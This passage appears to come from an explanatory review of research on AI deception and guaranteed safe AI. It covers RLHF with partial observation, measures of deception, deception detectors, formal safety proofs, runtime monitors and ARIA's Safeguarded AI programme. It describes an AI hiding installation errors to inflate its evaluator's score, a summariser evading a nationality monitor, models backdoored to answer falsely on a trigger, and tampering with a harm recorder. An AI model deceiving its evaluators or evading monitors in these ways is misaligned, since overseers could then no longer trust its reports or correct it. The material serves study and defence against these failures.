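Given those inputs, the check is useful in training. Sahbane and colleagues built a "shield" that lets the signaller adopt a higher-scoring policy only if the check finds no deception. They compared it with an older method that trains the signaller as though its action could not influence the target. Both methods produced honest signallers in the war game. In a second game, the signaller observes a number that the target has to bet on, and it earns points only through the target's bet. The signaller learned nothing under the older method,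 because ruling out all influence also rules out helpful advice. With the shield, it learned to report honestly. The shield needs a safe policy to start from, and checking every situation is practical only in small games.

### An evaluator who reads only the log

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of attempts at a task, a program infers from their choices how much they value each attempt, and the AI learns to produce attempts with a high inferred value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people see only part of each attempt.

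Let *s* be everything that happened in an attempt and *O*(*s*) the part that the evaluator sees. Let *G*(*s*) be the attempt's true value to the evaluator, and let *B*(*s*′, given *o*) be the probability that the evaluator assigns to *s*′ after seeing *o*. The evaluator's estimate is then

*G*obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′, given *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all the attempts *s*′ that could have happened. Ordinary RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it trains the AI to maximise the average of *G*obs instead of *G*.

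In one of their examples, an AI installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The evaluator reads only the log. The AI can suppress error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose an evaluator who finds no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI hid a failure.

| What happens after the driver is installed | What the log shows | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
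|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installation succeeds | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| It fails openly | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the AI hides the error | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
| The AI stops without trying CUDA | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |

The estimate of −2 is the average of −5 and 1. If the installation succeeds half the time, trying openly both is and looks worth 3.5 on average. Trying with suppressed errors is worth 3 but looks worth 4.5, so the AI learns to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the AI looks better than it would under the best policy and the evaluator overestimates it more. The definition doesn't mention intent, and the AI need not know that an evaluator exists.

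In this example, the AI stops benefiting from hiding errors only if the evaluator's suspicion exceeds five sixths, but that much suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the evaluator is 90% suspicious and the installation succeeds only one time in ten. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1. But the evaluator would value the resulting log at −4.4, while an open attempt at CUDA averages −2.5. The AI therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is not hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

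When what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, these two failures provably cover every case. If the best policy does not look best, and the one that looks best is not the best, then the one that looks best shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

### Working backwards from mistaken feedback

Developers who knew *B* could try to infer *G* from the evaluator's choices. This works for some tasks, but for others even a perfect belief model is not enough. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so developers can infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, adding 20 to the value of one and subtracting 20 from the other changes none of the choices. An AI that learned those altered values could have a strong incentive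 to suppress error messages.

In general, the choices determine *G* only up to an added constant and an added function *G*′. This function can be any sum of rewards for the system's individual states whose average under the evaluator's beliefs is zero for everything the evaluator might see. If the only such function is zero everywhere, the choices determine *G* up to the constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

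Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four cases. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. With a correct belief model, the AI found it in three, though they attribute one success to luck. In the remaining case, shown in the table, the AI still hid its errors.

The belief model *B* is the trusted part here. When the choices determine *G*, small errors in *B* cause only small errors in *G*. However, for each thing an evaluator might see, *B* has to give a probability for every complete history of the system, and nobody thinks about a thousand-line log in that way.

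Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replaced whole histories with features, such as whether a piece of code is valid and whether it has a security flaw. Let λᵢ(*s*) be how strongly feature *i* is really present in *s*, εᵢ(*o*) how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present after seeing *o*, and *R*ᵢ how much the evaluator values it. Then

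true value of *s* = Σ λᵢ(*s*) × *R*ᵢ,

evaluator's score for *o* = Σ εᵢ(*o*) × *R*ᵢ.

If the εs are known, the scores give equations for the *R*s. The *R*s and the λs then give the true value of any new attempt.

In one of their examples, an evaluator gives 3 points to a piece of code that she believes is valid and safe, although it has a security flaw. A program built on the assumption that she noticed the flaw will infer that valid code with a flaw is worth 3. A program that correctly models her as having missed it will infer only that valid code is worth 3. It has no information about how much she minds flaws, and her feedback would fit equally well with values that reward them.

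Now she scores a second piece of valid code, notices its flaw and gives it −7. Since validity is worth 3, a flaw must be worth −10. The first piece is therefore also worth −7 to her, although she gave it 3. The developers can thus work out what she wants even from feedback that contains mistakes, provided they know which mistakes she made.

The developers need the εs to interpret her scores and the λs to apply the result to new code. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, they need both the human simulator, which predicts what a viewer would think, and the direct translator, which reports what the AI knows.

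Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down the exact list of features in a person's head. They prove that a different list can be used instead if the person's features, both the real ones and the believed ones, are weighted sums of those on the list, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity. They suggest taking this list from inside a large AI model, because researchers have already extracted many interpretable features from such models. The proposal is preliminary, and it relies on the assumption that some AI's features can express what the evaluator believes, including her mistakes.

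### Measuring how far a listener is misled

Belief models also allow researchers to measure deception in conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, score a speaker by how far it moves a listener's beliefs away from the truth. The relevant facts are a list φ of zeros and ones, for instance 1 if a house has a garage and 0 if it doesn't. Let *b*₀ be the list of probabilities that the listener assigns to these facts at the start, and *b*ₙ the list after the speaker's *n* messages. Then

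belief misalignment = (‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖) / *n*,

where ‖ ‖ means adding up the absolute differences over all the facts.

Suppose a seller claims that a house has a garage when it has none, so φ is 0. Three buyers each start at 0.5.

| What the buyer assumes | Belief after the claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's claims are true 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| The seller's claims carry no information | 0.5 | 0 |
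| The seller's claims are false 95% of the time | 0.05 | −0.45 |

The same lie therefore gets three different scores. A phishing email likewise fools some recipients and not others. In their formal model, Abdulhai and colleagues assume a naive listener who, like the first buyer, trusts what the speaker states with a fixed high probability.

The score depends on both the listener and the facts. If a trusting patient reads "take ten tablets", their belief that ten is safe rises from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives a score of 0.45 in the house with 10 mg tablets and −0.45 in the house with 1 mg tablets. The score doesn't reflect what the assistant believed, so an honest mistake counts as much as a lie. Omissions are also hard to capture. If a buyer is already 80% sure that there is a garage and the seller says nothing about it, the buyer stays at 80% and the score is 0.

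Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether the measure matches people's judgement by having language models hold conversations in four settings: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over items. Twenty annotators rated how deceptive 60 of these dialogues were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and of 0.58 to 0.74 with four other measures. The second-best measure adds up how much the listener's beliefs change in either direction, so it treats a seller who corrects a buyer's mistake as being as deceptive as one who creates it. Sixty dialogues are too few to be sure that belief misalignment matches people's judgement better than this measure does.

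They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to sell houses while keeping belief misalignment low. Its belief misalignment was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 77.6% lower than the 0.49 of the developer's standard instruction-tuned version. It was also less successful at the sales task, scoring 0.40 instead of 0.53.

Ordinary instruction tuning lowered the 8B model's score from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition setting but raised a larger Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house setting. Such tuning usually includes feedback from people, so one would expect the increase if evaluators reward sellers for sounding good.

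The study used models that were already old when it appeared, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. It also had no human listeners, which is a more lasting limitation. Language models played the buyers, and another language model estimated the buyers' beliefs from the conversation. Both the training reward and the final score came from those estimates, so the trained seller may partly have learned what keeps a simulated buyer's estimated beliefs accurate. The evaluation is therefore reliable only if the list of true facts and the model of the listener are correct. Real house buyers may be more suspicious than the model, or know more about features such as garages.

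### What does a language model believe?

Unlike belief misalignment, the philosophical definition requires a view about the speaker's mind, because a deceiver must not hold the false belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain how hard this is to establish in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a detector for strategic deception by an AI requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that researchers do not yet have the necessary examples.

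One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can have simple causes. A stick insect misleads birds just by its shape. A dog that seems to be pretending it needs to go out may only have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, this simpler explanation is more likely. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think.

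Similar doubts arise about AI systems. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Its training data rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This fooled the monitor, but it is unclear whether the model planned to conceal something or just acquired a habit of harsher wording.

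The behavioural test in the war game asks what an agent would have done had it observed something else. For a language model, the obvious way to run this test is to change the prompt, but a new prompt may do more than supply an observation:

- It may start a role-play. In one test of honesty, the model has to play a secret service agent whose facility has had a security incident, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and added that its face was "a mask of professional calm". It seems to have been writing fiction, and a novelist who writes a liar's lines deceives nobody.
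- It may change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make it drop the claim. In the honesty test, it nearly always dropped its role once they told it to stop role-playing. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case calling itself Qwen was honest.
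- The model may take it as an instruction. In another test, the user explained that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan, which is not how someone who wanted to mislead the user would behave.

Smith and colleagues treat beliefs as part of a method for predicting behaviour. Anyone who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often make a good guess at the third. We can usually assume that animals act from hunger or fear, so their actions reveal something about their beliefs. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. In a plain conversation, its only actions are more words, so it can't do anything else that would contradict its claims. When an agent uses tools,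 its actions provide better evidence, but they also have more possible explanations.

A belief may not have a single exact content, however much evidence we have about it. Someone who has left a keycard at home may believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which of these they believe. Putnam argued that the meanings of words are indeterminate in a similar way.

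Some shortcuts help but don't remove the problem. Researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Smith and colleagues considered this a sound source of labels for models in late 2025, but it misses any deception that a model does not write down. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model, but checking that the model acquired it is as hard as the original problem.

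Another approach, used in *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), is to ask models to report separately how likely their answer is to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. Models often gave deceptive answers that they rated as easy to defend but unlikely to be true. People might be drawn to the defensible ones, since annotators who compared pairs of deceptive answers chose the more firmly held one 78% of the time when asked which they would be more likely to follow.

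Low reported belief was a good warning sign of deception. In randomly chosen pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, the deceptive answer had the lower reported belief up to 99% of the time when the instructions had asked for falsehoods, and up to 89% when they had not. However, a language model labelled the answers by reading the written reasoning, so both the labels and the test could have missed deception that did not appear in that reasoning. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when the question contained a trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers. Those reports may have been deceptive too, or the training may have changed the models' beliefs. Asad and colleagues note that self-reports do not directly establish an internal belief.

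### Deception without intent

If nobody can establish what an AI intends, one can try to define deception by its effects. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a long survey of the field, take this approach from biology, where researchers describe deceptive signals in animals without assuming that the animals mean to deceive. Under their definition, a signal from an AI to a receiver is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

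1. The receiver's resulting action benefits the AI, or could do so.
2. The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief.
3. That belief is out of line with the AI's own belief.

This definition covers omissions and misleading truths as well as false statements, and the receiver can be another AI or an automated grader. It also separates deception from ordinary error. Language models sometimes invent references, and a user impressed by one may rate the answer highly. Chen and colleagues count this as deception only if the pattern recurs in similar situations, becomes more likely as the reward for it grows, and experiments can show that it changes what receivers believe and do. An experimenter can check these conditions without looking inside the model.

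The first condition still requires someone to decide what counts as a benefit to the AI. One candidate is the reward it got in training, but Smith and colleagues warn that a training objective need not be the AI's own goal, just as animals do not think about spreading their genes. The second condition requires a model of the receiver, as in the war game.

The third condition is harder to reconcile with the aim of the definition, because it still depends on the AI's beliefs, though not on its intentions. It also allows deception without any falsehood. Suppose an assistant wrongly thinks that a patient's tablets hold 10 mg each, and for its own benefit persuades the patient that they hold 1 mg, which happens to be true. The assistant has deceived the patient under this definition, but not under the philosophical one, which requires a false belief. Chen and colleagues instead compare the receiver's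 belief with the truth when they define deception over a series of messages. By that standard, however, an AI also deceives if it repeatedly and sincerely passes on a mistake that benefits it.

Suppose the AI doctor earned a reward for every patient who accepted treatment 2. A patient who hears that 80% survive might conclude that the treatment harms nobody, and sensibly accept it. The first two conditions would then hold. The third depends on whether the AI also believes that the treatment harms nobody, which we can't tell from its advice alone.

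## Safety proofs relative to an explicit model of the world (from 2024)

If an AI doctor's advice doesn't reveal what the AI believes, one can ignore its beliefs and check each proposed action against a model of the patient that people can read. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general proposal with three parts. A world model predicts what would happen after a given output. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right. In Jackson's terms, the world model is the domain knowledge *K*, and the safety specification is closer to his requirement *R* than to his specification *S*, because it concerns effects in the world.

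Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

### A pump with a limit of 20 mg

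The proposal includes sketches of eight possible applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. A much smaller, invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a patient a dose of a drug every hour.

- World model: the patient starts with none of the drug in the body. Each hour, the body clears between a quarter and a half of whatever is there, and then the pump adds a dose.
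- Safety specification: the body never contains more than 20 mg.
- AI system: any program at all, as long as its doses pass through a simple gate that cuts anything above 5 mg down to 5 mg.

To prove that the system meets the specification, it is enough to show that if the amount is within the limit at one hour, it is still within the limit at the next. If the body contains at most 20 mg, at most 15 mg is left an hour later, and a dose of at most 5 mg brings the total to at most 20 mg again. The patient starts at 0 mg, so the amount never exceeds the limit. This argument is the certificate, and anyone can check it in a minute without examining the AI, which could be a neural network with a trillion parameters.

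Certificates for power grids or robots are far harder to find, but an untrusted AI can search for them if a small trusted program checks the result, as Lean's kernel checks proofs.

When chance is involved, a certificate can be a score for every possible state of the world. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and never rises on average. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. If it starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at most 0.001. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game and cannot borrow has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching £1,000.

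Suppose the patient has kidney disease and clears only a tenth of the drug each hour. At the maximum dose, the amounts after each dose are 5, 9.5, 13.6, 17.2 and 20.5 mg, so the fifth dose exceeds the limit. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this patient because its model assumes faster clearance.

The designer could widen the model to include such patients. The gate would then have to cut doses to 2 mg, because nine tenths of 20 mg is 18 mg. A patient who clears half the drug each hour would never have more than 4 mg in the body, which may be too little to work.

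### Grading the three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
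| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with some concepts learned by neural networks | Automated attacks guided by the system's outputs |
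| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, but trying likely failures first |
| 8 | | | Sampling with a known bound on what it has not covered |
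| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates only verifiers at Levels 8 to 10 as strong enough. The pump's proof is at Level 10, but its specification is at Level 3, and its world model can reach roughly Level 3 if doctors check it.

A Level 5 world model avoids the difficulty only for specifications that can hold in every possible world, and few can. One example is "the output is in ascending order," if it is about a program's output alone. No dosing rule qualifies, because in some possible world a trace of the drug kills the patient. Even a perfect Level 4 model would not be enough by itself because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

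They also want the world model to express two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with probabilities, such as a 5% chance that a sensor fails. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, has no probabilities. The pump's model is Knightian, since it allows any clearance between a quarter and a half without assigning them probabilities. In the formal definition, a world model can return a set of probability distributions, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them.

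Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. A model might include every button a nurse could press, without predicting which one she will. This keeps the model simple enough to read. But if the nurse's possible actions include refilling the pump with the wrong drug, no dosing rule can be proved safe.

### Putting harm into the specification

A limit of 20 mg is only a proxy for harm. For a more general specification, Dalrymple and colleagues use a simplified version of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition of harm. This requires the world model to be a causal model with a default utility. The specification could require the probability of causing harm to stay below one in a million, and the verifier would try to prove this within the model.

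Someone still has to choose the default. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme based on these ideas, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. That works badly for a pump whose patient would die without the drug, because a fatal overdose leaves the patient no worse off than doing nothing would.

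Dalrymple and colleagues present their definition as a starting point and say that using it in a complex model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". They warn that a capable planner may exploit any proxy for harm, much as an attacker would.

### The weakest link

A proof can make harm very unlikely in the model, but users also need to know how likely it is in the world. Let *M* be the event that the model is right about everything relevant to the specification. Then

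Pr[harm] = Pr[harm and *M*] + Pr[harm and not *M*] ≤ Pr[harm, given *M*] + Pr[not *M*].

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a billion if the model is right, and its users are 99% confident in the model. The overall chance of harm is then at most 0.000000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. Tightening the proof's bound to one in a trillion would still leave about 1%, while halving the doubt about the model would roughly halve the total. The true chance of harm may be much lower, because an action can turn out safe even if the model is wrong, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

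The chance that the model has been wrong at some point also grows over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model, it should do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For hourly doses and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 85% over a week. They suggest that operators could run a system for a limited period and then require a new verification.

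The 99% has to come from outside the proof, for instance from how well similar models have predicted events. This evidence has the same weakness as ordinary testing, since the next patient may differ from all earlier ones.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) that with a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers would still have to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

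Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this. They argued that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. In the pump example, a doctor who reads that every patient clears at least a quarter of the drug each hour can object that some kidney patients don't. Asking what could go wrong might have revealed the same problem, but it could not have provided the proof's assurance that no sequence of doses breaks the limit as long as the clearance figure is right. So moving the problem can be worthwhile if it leaves people with a short list of claims they know how to check.

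Hatfield-Dodds also argued that even a small modern AI model has far too many internal numbers to reason about formally. Supporters of the proposal largely agree, so they put a gate between the AI and the world and prove things about the gate.

He was most critical of a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans. He thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Simulating a human body is a long way off. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells.

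Supporters reply that the machine could refuse any order that isn't on a list approved by a safety board, so it wouldn't need to predict what a sequence would do. Engineers can prove that a machine follows such a list, but biologists still have to decide what belongs on it. For viruses, supporters also suggest blocking any sequence whose proteins might get the virus into a human cell. This check would need far less than a simulated body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies.

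These replies defend the more modest versions of the idea. Dalrymple and colleagues' list of easier targets includes synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to one of their eight sketches, an AI that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

A modeller also can't know whose minds to include, because a chatbot's answer may end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger. Supporters mostly concede this. They recommend the approach for fields with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, and consider open conversation a poor fit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves thought that a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. Narrowing the proposal in this way makes it more credible,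 but it then doesn't cover the assistant that printed "take ten tablets".

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more ambitiously, that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might propose.

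### Falling back when reality departs from the model

Dalrymple and colleagues add a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicts and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. Suppose the pump has an accurate blood sensor. After the first 5 mg dose, the model predicts that at most 3.75 mg will be left an hour later. In the patient with kidney disease, the sensor measures 4.5 mg, so the pump can stop long before the amount reaches 20 mg.

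A monitor doesn't make the model more likely to be right, but it can make a wrong model less harmful. The bound becomes

Pr[harm] ≤ Pr[harm, given *M*] + Pr[not *M*] × Pr[harm, given not *M*].

If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the monitor and backup ensure that a wrong model leads to harm at most one time in ten, the guaranteed upper bound on the probability of harm falls from about 1% to about 0.1%.

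The guarantee is conditional on the model, and a monitor checks that condition as far as its sensors allow. This answers critics who have remarked that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. A more serious limitation is that the monitor can detect a problem too late. If a nurse loads a vial that is ten times too strong, the first "5 mg" dose delivers 50 mg before the sensor detects the error.

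The backup also has to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so its backup has to bring the car to a safe state. A good backup can give the AI more freedom. If it is safe to stop the drug for a while, the gate can allow any dose that keeps the amount at or below 20 mg, since the amount can only fall after the pump stops. A new patient could then get 20 mg at once instead of waiting for several small doses. The gate has to check only one hour ahead, but it still depends on the clearance figure.

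### A bound over many models

An AI could consider several candidate world models instead of relying on one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one of the candidates is true. If nobody knows which one, the safe course is to use the highest estimate of harm that any of them gives. But a large set will usually include a model that predicts disaster whatever the AI does, so Bengio and colleagues exclude models that the evidence has made implausible.

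Each theory starts with a prior probability. After every observation, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted it well and lowers the others. The AI then ranks the theories from most to least probable and chooses a number α between 0 and 1. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

The theorem concerns a chosen error rate δ. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every possible action,

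Pr[harm, under the true theory] ≤ the highest Pr[harm] under any theory the AI has kept.

The proof uses the gambler's argument again. If the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's current probability never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability therefore never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. In that case the AI always keeps the true theory, because the combined probability it compares with is never more than 1, so the highest estimate among the kept theories is at least as high as the true one.

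Suppose the AI controlling the pump has three theories.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance that the next dose causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| The patient and the vial are normal | 0.90 | 0% |
| The patient clears the drug slowly | 0.09 | 20% |
| The vial is ten times too strong | 0.01 | 100% |

The average over the three theories is 2.8%. With α = 0.05, the AI keeps the top two theories and gets a bound of 20%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and gets a bound of 100%, so it refuses to give the dose.

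The right α depends on the prior probability of the true theory. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the designer has to decide how low a prior the guarantee should cover. If a strong vial has a prior of 0.01, α must be below 0.0005 to cover it with an error rate of 5%. A lower α covers more theories but blocks more harmless actions.

Bengio and colleagues have a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. With enough observations, the true theory becomes the most probable, and the AI only has to consult the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The result doesn't give the number of observations needed.

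Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. If nobody thought of the strong vial, the bound for the next dose could be 20% when the true probability is 100%. If the gate allows actions with a bound of up to *c*, and ε is the chance that the true theory is missing from the list, the guarantee for any one allowed action is *c* + δ + ε, which is the weakest-link bound again. Bengio and colleagues hope that future work can use partial theories instead of requiring one that describes everything correctly.

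Another difficulty is that the theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the recorder works, so the evidence favours neither, just as the training score could not separate the two reporters in the vault. If the recorder fails, the new data favour the wrong theory, the one about records. With a small enough α, the AI will very probably keep both theories on its list until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the AI can try to avoid the first instance of tampering.

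Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten options. The AI earned rewards for up to 25 turns, but a reward above a threshold made the machine explode. The AI's list of theories included all 1,024 possible hidden rules, so the main assumption held by design. Over 10,000 rounds, a very low α prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action, and a high α allowed frequent explosions. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories.

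The number of explosions also depended on how much risk the gate accepted. Even a gate given the true rule led to many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk on each turn, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by Britain's public Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to Ammann, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should only operate behind a gate.

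ARIA planned to fund tools for writing models and checking proofs, a group that would train AI to use them, and applications in areas such as energy and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory teams, one of which works on supermartingale certificates. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes an application team that set out to use PRISM, an existing verification tool, to give quantitative guarantees for AI that manages business processes.

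In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money into the tools. It later also dropped the planned second round of physical applications, though the existing projects continued.

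Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, then took over as director. In her May 2026 plan, she adds that timely international agreement on gates had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. Still, cybersecurity needs a much shorter world model than medicine does. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for proposals, argues that when an attacker can only send bits to a computer, the attack works by exploiting code that behaves in unintended ways. One can in principle describe everything the code is allowed to do and prove that it does nothing else. The call excludes attacks that rely on tricking people, badly configured systems or physical leaks. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of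 cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks that involve something these proofs would not cover.

Even for digital attacks, ARIA doesn't rely on proofs alone. It warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and trusted components may fail. It therefore sets aside one week of every eight-week cycle for an independent team to try to break the verified systems.

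The other obstacle is the labor that proofs require. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, and ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce that labor. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million by early December 2026. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

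The most concrete work ARIA describes outside cybersecurity is on the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply chains. The team is now working with companies to turn these models into tools that help deliver more drugs on time. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027, and one open question Ammann lists is how quickly its methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields.
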